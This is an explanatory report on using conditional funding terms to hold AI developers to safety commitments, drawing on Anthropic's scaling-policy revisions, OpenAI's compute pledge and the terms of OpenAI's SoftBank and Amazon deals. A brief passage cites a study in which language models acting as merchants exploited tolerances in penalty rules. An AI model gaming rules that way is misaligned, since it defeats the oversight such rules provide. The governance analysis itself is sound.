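# Staged funding, clawbacks and reversion clauses as ways to make AI developers keep safety commitments

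## What are these instruments, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Staged funding, clawbacks and reversion clauses are contract terms that make money or property depend on what the recipient does after signing. Under staged funding, the funder pays each instalment only after the recipient meets an agreed condition. A clawback entitles the funder to recover money it has already paid, and a reversion clause returns an asset, a licence or a control right to whoever gave it. Drug companies, banks and governments have used such terms for decades. The case for using them on AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, starts from a weakness in the safety promises those companies have made so far.

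Many large developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since followed. The developer writes the framework, mostly judges its own compliance, and can change the text. Such a promise is easy to make but may be very hard to keep later, when keeping it means tying up scarce chips or holding back a model while competitors release theirs. Two promises from 2023 ran into this difficulty.

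### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security and deployment measures. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The company committed to pause training, or delay release, whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its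 finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the whole policy unilaterally.

The same 2023 document also set out how it could be changed. The board of directors could approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. The document made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. Nobody outside the company had to agree to a change, and the policy didn't entitle anyone to payment if one was made.

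The first changes were small. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that the October 2024 version then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. According to Williams and Freund, that version also widened the emergency exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. All of this may have been in good faith, and three days is trivial, but Anthropic was setting the deadline and the standard for its own commitments. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment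 not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It would delay if it has a clear lead in building such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case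 that the catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026), adds that the thresholds turned out to be hard to read. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company probably could not achieve some of the security that higher levels seemed to require. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in a personal essay (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) that rigid commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, and that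 staff who find a rule unreasonable will work to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. Williams and Freund report a related worry that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures.

Critics answered that a promise its maker can withdraw at will was never a commitment. One reader, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the episode as a question of trust and said the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible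 for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that it could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word, but both sides accept what matters for enforcement: the board could change the policy, and did so before the expensive part fell due. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the policy, before that change, with pushing the company to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. This is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that an unenforced promise can influence a developer when compliance is affordable,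 and that outside money might matter when it is not. Later revisions have not restored the commitment. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and a later revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the text does not cover.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised that, over the following four years, this work would get 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned.

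Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said that access got worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, while one said that the shortage dated from the start. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

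One of the sources also told Kahn that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the compute in each of four years, 5% a year, or one or two per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without breaking its commitment. The pledge also referred to compute "secured to date" in July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If the company's total later grew fivefold, 20% of the original amount would be 4% of the new total.

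That summer, members of the US Senate asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't dedicating that much, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company over several years. Altman said the same in a post in August 2024, NDTV reported. This does not contradict Kahn's sources, because a company can give one team too little computing power while counting other work towards the total. But the original announcement committed the 20% to the superalignment problem, so the later wording looks like a broader promise that is easier to keep. To show that OpenAI had broken even the broader promise, an outsider would have needed its internal records and an agreed definition of safety work.

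Developers sometimes adopt expensive safety measures that no contract requires. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and estimated that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its compute use (separate from the 20% it had pledged). Anthropic saw no need to pause. Conditional funding addresses the narrower problem of a developer that has made a promise and no longer wants to keep it.

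### The instruments, and who holds the money

A tranche is one instalment of promised money, which the funder pays only when its conditions are met or waived. For example, a homeowner might pay a builder a third of the price when the foundations are finished, a third when the roof is finished and the rest on completion. The event that releases a tranche is called a milestone, and a waiver is the funder's decision not to insist on it. Until a tranche is released, the money stays with the funder or in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out under rules that both sides agreed in advance.

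With a clawback, the recipient gets the money first and has to repay it if they break a condition. For example, an employer might pay a new recruit's moving costs but require repayment if the recruit leaves within a year. To enforce the clawback, the funder has to recover money that the recipient may have already spent. An AI developer would probably have spent it on chips and salaries.

OpenAI has had a clawback that could work against safety. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements letting the company take back their vested equity, shares they had already earned, if they criticised it in public. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and he was embarrassed by it. But fear of losing equity was one reason Kahn's sources gave for staying anonymous. Even without being invoked, the clause apparently discouraged people from speaking who were well placed to report a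 broken safety promise.

Malus is the cancellation of deferred pay before the employer has handed it over. For example, a salesperson earns a bonus in spring, payable at Christmas, but loses it in October when the order it was based on turns out to be fictitious. Malus is easier to carry out than a clawback because the employer still holds the money, but it applies only to pay that hasn't been handed over.

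A reversion clause returns something, usually not cash, to whoever gave it if the recipient breaks a condition. For example, a family might give a town a field for use as a park, on the condition that the family gets it back if the town builds on it. In an AI deal, the asset that reverts might be a licence to use a technology or a seat on a board. Investors already attach conditions to the money they give AI developers, so the form of such deals would be familiar even where a safety condition was new.

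### What makes a commitment binding

Here, a commitment is binding if the developer loses something by breaking it and cannot avoid that loss by changing its own policy. Suppose that in 2023 a funder had promised Anthropic $1 billion, payable in March 2026, provided that the pause rule of September 2023 was still in force. The board could still have voted for version 3.0 in February 2026, but Anthropic would then have lost the billion unless the funder granted a waiver, because the contract would refer to the 2023 text and the board cannot amend a contract alone. A developer can still break a binding commitment, and the sum may be too small to change its mind.

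Reputation meets part of this test. Anthropic drew criticism for changing its policy, and Williams and Freund argue that the old commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. But nobody fixed the size of that penalty beforehand, and a developer can reduce it by explaining itself well. A contract states the size of the penalty, but it also needs a verifiable condition, meaning one whose breach someone could prove to a court or an arbitrator. OpenAI's 20% pledge, as announced, would have been a poor candidate.

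The law already imposes some costs of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

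Both laws leave much of the substance to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, developers define what level of risk is acceptable. Neither law sets a capability level at which every developer must stop training, or requires a share of compute to go to safety research. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and continues to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Promises like the two from 2023 therefore remain largely at the companies' discretion, and a contract could cover them.

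### How such terms go wrong

Manipulation means meeting a condition's wording or metric without achieving its purpose. For example, a developer that receives a tranche of funding for completing fifty safety tests could choose fifty that its model is sure to pass.

Renegotiation means changing or waiving the agreed terms after signing, often once the developer has missed a condition. An investor may well pay anyway when it already holds shares that would lose value if the developer ran short of cash.

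Holdup occurs when one party has invested and become dependent on the other, which uses that dependence to extract better terms. For example, once a developer has ordered chips expecting the next tranche, a funder could threaten to declare a safety condition unmet unless the developer sells it shares at a lower price.

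## How large must a conditional payment be to change a developer's decision?

Suppose a developer has promised a funder that it will finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model, and now wants to release the model early. Assume that the developer cares only about money, and that a 50% chance of losing $2 billion weighs on it exactly as much as a certain loss of $1 billion. Its decision then depends on four quantities:

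- B is what the developer gains from the breach, such as the revenue and market share from an earlier release.
- q is the chance that the funder can establish the breach in time to act on it.
- r is the chance that the funder, having established the breach, goes on to enforce the condition.
- L is what the developer loses if the funder does enforce.

A developer that complies gives up B. One that breaches collects B and loses L with probability q × r. Complying is at least as good as breaching when

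q × r × L ≥ B.

The same reasoning applies to fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case under India's data protection law in which a company can save 100 million rupees a year by not complying. If the regulator catches it, the company faces a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage of another 1 billion. Even a 3% chance of a penalty is then enough to make compliance pay, so deterrence depends on whether the regulator has the staff to find breaches. Penalties for AI developers may not be this large relative to the gains from breaking a commitment.

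In an invented example, releasing a model two months early gains the developer $4 billion, and L, its loss if the funder enforces, is $10 billion. The chance that the funder establishes the breach in time (q) is 0.6, and the chance that it then enforces (r) is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $3 billion, which is less than the gain, so the breach is profitable. To deter it at the same odds, L would have to reach about $13.3 billion. With L at $10 billion, raising r to about 0.67 or q to 0.8 would have the same effect.

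Reputational damage can make up part of the shortfall. If discovery would cost the developer about $1.7 billion in lost customers and staff, whether or not the funder enforced, the original $10 billion would be just enough. Vague wording increases the payment needed. Suppose a developer that complies faces a 10% chance that the funder withholds the money, by mistake or on a pretext. Breaching then raises the chance of losing the money by only 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, and L has to be $20 billion.

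### The gain from breach and the chance of discovery

B depends heavily on competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for commercial leadership, using inputs from a published scenario rather than measurements. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Only about a tenth of the pressure to go that fast comes from impatience for profit and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. The rest comes from the prize for beating rivals, which a conditional payment would have to outweigh. Binding every lab to the same condition would remove the fear of falling behind, but any one of them could still get ahead by breaching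 it.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The signatories accept safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits may raise q, but without a penalty L includes only damage to reputation. Each lab also gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

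Developers may want some things that no payment could offset. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. This is only an intuition, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it points to a limit of the incentive condition, since two months' revenue is a poor measure of B for someone who expects to build the most important technology in history.

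Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, either of which might secretly continue. If monitoring turns up evidence randomly at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In the paper's example, a country that cheats undetected gains 0.7 units more than it would by cooperating, and detection lowers its payoff by 2.2 units. A detection chance of 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%, is therefore enough to deter it. Over a 12-month window, even light monitoring that produces a finding about every 31 months on average would reach that level.

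But the example makes a funder's position look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the other country is sure to respond once it has evidence, because it does better by racing again than by waiting, so r is 1, whereas a funder might grant a waiver. Second, a 32% chance of detection only makes cheating and complying equally attractive, and a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. A funder that badly wants to avoid a breach, and isn't sure of its estimate of B, should therefore aim well above the minimum.

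### What the developer loses when the money stops

In the worked example, L was the full $10 billion. That is roughly right for a grant but much too high for an equity investment, because the investor gets shares in return. A developer that loses the tranche keeps those shares and can sell them to someone else, so it loses only the difference between the two deals.

If the funder had agreed to buy 100 million shares at $100 each and the next best investor will pay only $90, the developer has to issue about 111 million shares to raise the same $10 billion. The extra 11 million shares are worth about $1.1 billion at the original price. In general, replacing a tranche of size T at a fractional discount d costs the developer T × d / (1 − d). With L at $1.1 billion, the expected loss in the worked example falls from $3 billion to about $0.33 billion, while the gain from the breach is $4 billion.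 To deter the breach, the tranche would have to be $120 billion at the same 10% discount, or the replacement price for a $10 billion tranche would have to be 57% below the original price.

A share price fixed in advance can even reverse the incentive to comply. If the agreed price is $100 and the developer's shares have risen to $150 when the tranche falls due, the funder can buy $15 billion worth of shares for $10 billion. The developer's existing shareholders would be $5 billion better off if the deal collapsed and the company raised the money elsewhere. A safety condition on the tranche would therefore give them a reason to want a breach, at a time when the company was thriving and had the most to gain from releasing models quickly.

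L can also be larger than the formula predicts. During a market panic, there may be no other investor willing to provide the money in the weeks when the developer needs it, and a developer that cannot pay for chips it has ordered could lose far more than the value of the tranche. A developer with large cash reserves could wait for the panic to pass, though.

A developer gives up no shares in return for a grant, so losing a $10 billion grant costs it nearly $10 billion unless another donor replaces the money. A $13.3 billion grant would therefore deter the breach in the example as effectively as a $120 billion equity tranche. Customers have less leverage than the size of their contracts suggests, because a developer that loses a $10 billion government contract loses only the profit on it, or less if it can sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

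The developer also has to agree to the condition. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models ordinary AI errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and finds that a compulsory minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, but that a strict minimum lowers profits and may drive the AI provider out of the market. Turning down an investor is much easier than leaving a market. A developer that can get unconditional money on the same terms has no reason to accept a condition, so the funder has to offer better terms, such as a higher share price. The developer would lose that advantage by breaching the condition. Unless other funding becomes scarcer after the deal is signed, an equity investor who wants L to be $13.3 billion has to offer terms about $13.3 billion better than the market's, in effect adding a grant to the investment.

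Alternatively, the developer could put its own money in escrow and forfeit it after a breach, which would make L the whole deposit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers having the US government make such a deposit to convince other countries that it will hold back. In principle the deposit can be as large as the promise requires, but the paper warns that any politically feasible sum may do little to offset the economic and military benefits of powerful AI, and that it is unclear when the depositor should get its money back. A company would face the same problems, and it could not spend the money on chips while it was in escrow.

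### Tranche or clawback

A clawback needs one more term in the incentive condition. If f is the fraction of the money that the funder manages to recover, the developer complies when

q × r × f × L ≥ B.

For money withheld before payment, f is 1. For money already paid it may be much lower.

But a clawback gives the funder longer to discover the breach, because it might run for years after the payment date, whereas a funder can withhold a tranche only if it learns of the breach before that date. Suppose the 0.6 chance of discovery in the worked example applies to a tranche due 12 months after the breach. If evidence keeps turning up at the same rate, Gan's formula gives a 0.84 chance of discovery within 24 months and 0.94 within 36. A two-year clawback is then at least as strong a deterrent as the tranche if the funder can recover at least 71% of the money (0.6 / 0.84). The table compares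 several forms of the same hypothetical $10 billion payment, with r at 0.5 throughout.

| Form of the $10 billion | q | Loss if the funder enforces | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant tranche, due in 12 months | 0.60 | $10bn | $3.0bn |
| Grant with a 24-month clawback, all recovered | 0.84 | $10bn | $4.2bn |
| Grant with a 24-month clawback, half recovered | 0.84 | $5bn | $2.1bn |
| Equity tranche, replaced at a 10% lower price | 0.60 | $1.1bn | $0.3bn |

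Only the fully recoverable clawback outweighs the $4 billion gain, and the table probably overstates its deterrent effect. A funder can withhold a tranche by doing nothing but has to pursue a clawback, so r is likely to be lower for a clawback. The developer also gains from a breach immediately but may not have to repay anything for two years. Gan makes the same point about countries that cheat. If they discount the future, being caught late hurts them less, so deterring them takes more monitoring.

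When a funder pays in tranches, its leverage ends with the last payment. After that, the developer loses nothing under the contract by dropping its safety measures. The funder could make each tranche subject to a clawback, so that it always had some money to withhold or recover until the last clawback expired.

### One threshold or a sliding scale

A condition can put the whole sum at risk once the developer crosses a single threshold, or it can take away more as the breach gets worse. In the worked example, suppose that each month of early release is worth $2 billion. With a single threshold, any early release puts the same $10 billion at risk, for an expected loss of $3 billion. This deters the developer from releasing one month early but not two. A developer that does breach has no reason to stop at two months, because releasing even earlier doesn't increase the expected loss.

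On a sliding scale, the funder takes away more money for each extra month. To deter every month of early release at the same odds, it would have to take away about $6.7 billion a month. If it had only $10 billion and took away $5 billion a month, the developer's expected loss would be $1.5 billion a month, and it would gain even by releasing one month early. So with limited money, a threshold is better at deterring small breaches, and a scale that takes enough per month is better at deterring large ones. A mixture, with $10 billion at risk for any breach and $5 billion more for each month, would deter releases up to six months early, but the funder would need $40 billion at stake.

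*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had language models act as merchants who could make false claims in a simulated market, and told one to exploit any tolerance in the rules. When a rule penalised merchants only if complaints crossed a threshold, harm was 0.52 to 0.71 on the paper's scale, because the merchant could keep making sales between penalties. A rule that charged for every complaint above the tolerated level held harm to between 0.24 and 0.35. The model tended to overshoot the tolerance, so a company's lawyers and accountants would probably exploit a threshold more skilfully.

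Larger breaches may also be easier to detect. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies penalties for companies that copy a rival's model by training on its outputs. The required penalty depends on the chance of catching the smallest amount of forbidden copying, and on how quickly that chance rises as the company copies more. A funder that could easily spot a six-month breach but might miss a one-week breach could raise its charge for small breaches to make up for the lower chance of finding them.

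### Harms too large to price

Ideally, a developer would have to pay for any harm it caused and would weigh that cost before acting. This fails when the harm exceeds the developer's total assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot pay more than they have. In the model, people with few enough assets take no care when they are liable for any harm they cause.

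In another invented case, an AI developer is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $20 billion. The developer has $200 billion of assets and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it will go ahead for a gain of $4 billion. Making a $10 billion tranche conditional on no disaster occurring would add at most $0.1 billion to its expected loss, and nothing if the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway.

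Insurance has limits. Trout estimates that no single company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and notes that nobody can insure against human extinction. Shavell adds that compulsory insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. A minimum asset requirement, which Shavell (2005) studies further, reduces the problem only up to the minimum and shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case.

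A funder can do better by making the money conditional on a precaution instead of an outcome. If the developer loses the tranche for skipping safety tests, whether or not anything goes wrong, L only has to outweigh the gain from skipping them, which may be far smaller than the possible harm. Shavell finds the same advantage in negligence law, under which people pay only if they failed to take proper care. Because taking that care frees them from liability, they have reason to take it even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. But this approach relies on the funder choosing the right precautions, and a developer still cannot lose more than it has. At the odds in the worked example, even the threat of losing $200 billion would deter only breaches worth up to $60 billion to the developer.

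### Why investors stage their funding

Venture capitalists stage funding to protect their own money. If a project needs $10 million, an investor who pays $2 million at first can stop funding it if the early results are bad and keep the other $8 million. This option to abandon is worth more when the project's prospects are more uncertain.

The other main benefit of staged funding is that it limits a founder's power to renegotiate. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) starts from the fact that a founder cannot credibly promise not to renegotiate once the investor's money has gone in. Suppose a company needs $10 million and will be worth $16 million when finished, but only if the founder stays. If the investor pays everything at the start, the founder can threaten to leave the next day, before there is anything someone else could finish. An equal split of the $16 million would give the investor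 $8 million, less than it paid, so an investor who expects this refuses to fund a worthwhile project. If the investor pays in stages, the founder's early work has produced prototypes and patents by the time the last instalment is due. If these would be worth $6 million without the founder, the two sides bargain over only the other $10 million. With an equal split, the investor gets the $6 million plus half of the $10 million, or $11 million in total.

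The evidence broadly fits both explanations. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, found that, among 794 venture-backed firms, investors checked more often on those that spent more on research and had fewer tangible assets. Meng (2023), in *Friends versus Funding*, found that founders with better opportunities elsewhere received smaller and more frequent rounds, as Neher's account predicts. But Meng measured those opportunities partly through Facebook friendships between regions, an indirect measure of whether a particular founder might leave. Staging also continues after companies go public. *Public market staging* reports that research-intensive companies raise less money at their stock market listing, relative to their needs, than other companies do.

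Staging is not in itself a safety measure, because investors use the option to abandon when a company's prospects get worse, and an early release that breaches a safety condition may improve them. Most staging also leaves the conditions for later funding open. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) studied 464 investment rounds in German companies and found staging in 70% of those it could classify. In 59% of the staged cases, the investor and the company negotiated each new round when the company needed money. Only 17% relied solely on milestones fixed in the original contract, and the rest combined the two methods.

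A safety condition needs payment terms that are fixed in advance. If the funder can refuse the next round for any reason, a developer that complies may still get nothing, so it has less to lose by breaching. But Bienz and Hirsch found that investors and founders were more likely to fix the terms in advance when they expected the founder to have little bargaining power later. A leading AI developer with several willing investors has strong bargaining power, so its funding contracts may be less likely to include fixed terms.

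## What conditions are attached to the money AI developers already receive?

The leading AI developers have accepted fixed terms despite their strong bargaining power. Since 2024, investors and suppliers have promised OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars that depend on corporate restructurings, revenue targets, chip deliveries or stock market listings. Many of these terms appear in press releases and securities filings, but the companies redacted some of the most important passages.

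### SoftBank and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started as a non-profit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, investors could withdraw their money if OpenAI failed to become a fully for-profit company. OpenAI in turn asked the investors not to fund five other companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

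The following spring SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, tied a much larger sum to the same restructuring. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal of up to $40 billion in two closings, the dates on which an investor pays and receives its securities. The first closing, in April 2025, was for $10 billion. The size of the second, planned for December, depended on whether OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", the rules that decide which investors share in a company's profits and in what order. The second closing would be for up to $30 billion if the subsidiary did this by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026, and for $10 billion otherwise.

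So $20 billion, part of it from co-investors, depended on one event with a deadline. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that OpenAI could then look for other investors to make up the difference. As with any equity tranche, OpenAI's real loss would have been the worse terms it got from those investors.

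OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors contributed $11 billion, which brought the deal to $41 billion, slightly above its planned size.

SoftBank's tranche probably sped up a restructuring that OpenAI's managers already wanted. Ghaffary wrote that the terms gave OpenAI an incentive to restructure quickly, and the timing fits. But OpenAI's October 2024 investors had negotiated over its intention to restructure months before SoftBank's deal, and a more conventional company would find it easier to raise money from other investors. OpenAI also had to reach an agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. The two companies revised their partnership in October 2025. GeekWire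 reports that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The SoftBank deal is therefore weak evidence that a tranche could make a developer do something it would rather avoid, as a safety condition must.

Public officials also influenced the outcome. Ghaffary reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was planning to make its for-profit arm independent of the non-profit. A month later, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank's published condition covered the division of profits, which OpenAI could change without making the for-profit arm independent.

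SoftBank's next $30 billion was split into three equal instalments, none of which depended on such an event. According to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), it paid the second on 1 July 2026 and planned to pay the third on 1 October, or possibly earlier if OpenAI listed its shares. SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion on the day of the July payment, so the schedule may have served mainly to give it time to raise the money.

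### Inside Amazon's contract with OpenAI

Amazon had to publish most of the text of its agreement with OpenAI, so outsiders can see how a tranche of this size works. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) contains a letter, dated 27 February 2026, in which an Amazon subsidiary commits to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares, in addition to $15 billion due at the end of March. The letter fixes the number of shares at 50,895,254, or about $687.69 each, and Amazon itself guarantees the payment.

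Two events would oblige Amazon to buy shares. The first is a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon blacked out the definition and mentions only "specified milestones" in its public summary. OpenAI has to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after it receives the notice. If OpenAI sends the notice late, it still gets the money, but correspondingly later.

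The second event is a stock market listing. OpenAI must give notice at least six weeks before it expects to list. Amazon pays four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later.

The technology publication The Information reported that the conditions of the Amazon deal might include reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. Sam Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took to suggest that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, so his remark doesn't rule out one that pays out at that point.

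#### Amazon's right to buy early

Before a listing, Amazon can also buy any or all of the shares at any time, so OpenAI could receive the money without reaching the milestone. If OpenAI's shares rose to $1,000, Amazon would want to buy them for $687.69 whether or not OpenAI had reached the milestone. If they fell 30% below that price, Amazon would prefer to wait, but reaching the milestone would let OpenAI make it pay $35 billion for shares worth $24.5 billion.

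The milestone therefore protects OpenAI if Amazon loses interest in investing. It does much less to give Amazon control over OpenAI, because Amazon can still invest if OpenAI misses the milestone. A safety milestone with the same structure would put little money at risk while the developer was doing well and the funder was eager to invest.

#### What must be true on the payment date

Even after a triggering event, Amazon does not have to pay unless several conditions hold at closing. OpenAI must have kept its promises under the related agreements in all material respects. Its statements about itself in the share purchase agreement must still be accurate, though most errors count only if they have a "Material Adverse Effect". Regulators must have given the necessary approvals, and OpenAI must not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon blacked out three further conditions, one about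 unnamed "Specified Events" and two about commercial agreements.

The letter between Amazon and OpenAI requires OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer to certify that the company's statements are accurate and that it has kept its promises. The clause doesn't require an outside auditor, so Amazon relies on OpenAI's own statement. The letter caps each side's liability at the unpaid part of the commitment, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, so a deliberately false certificate could cost OpenAI more than the cap.

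OpenAI must also use reasonable best efforts to tell Amazon about its own Specified Events within two business days of its senior management finding out. Judging from the surrounding clauses, such an event appears to suspend Amazon's obligation without cancelling it. The payment date moves to five business days after the condition is satisfied or waived. If the event happened before a listing and has not ended 12 months after it, the commitment expires. A contract could treat a safety failure the same way, by suspending payment while the developer fixes the problem and cancelling it if the problem isn't fixed by a set date.

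#### Who can change the terms

Amazon can waive the closing conditions that protect it. The two companies can also amend or waive any term by written consent, and nobody else can enforce the letter. If one of the blacked-out conditions concerned safety, Amazon could drop it without asking anyone outside the deal, and the public might never know it had existed.

Amazon and the developer it agreed to fund can each ask a Delaware court to order the other to meet its obligations. Amazon's commitment ends on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the companies' joint collaboration agreement terminates. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would terminate it, as GeekWire points out. Amazon's investment thus depends partly on a commercial partnership from which Amazon also profits.

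#### How the money was paid

Amazon paid the $35 billion long before the deadline. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a 31 July 2026 filing in which Amazon disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion of that amount in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not give a reason for paying.

According to *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张's Chinese-language account of a Financial Times story, OpenAI had not reached the technological milestone either. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership.

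Amazon was free to buy early, so none of this shows that it waived a condition. The second-quarter payment looks voluntary, since a mandatory notice would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. That isn't certain, because Amazon blacked out part of the clause and the letter allows a partial purchase when the law prevents a full one.

### Google, Amazon and Broadcom's money for Anthropic

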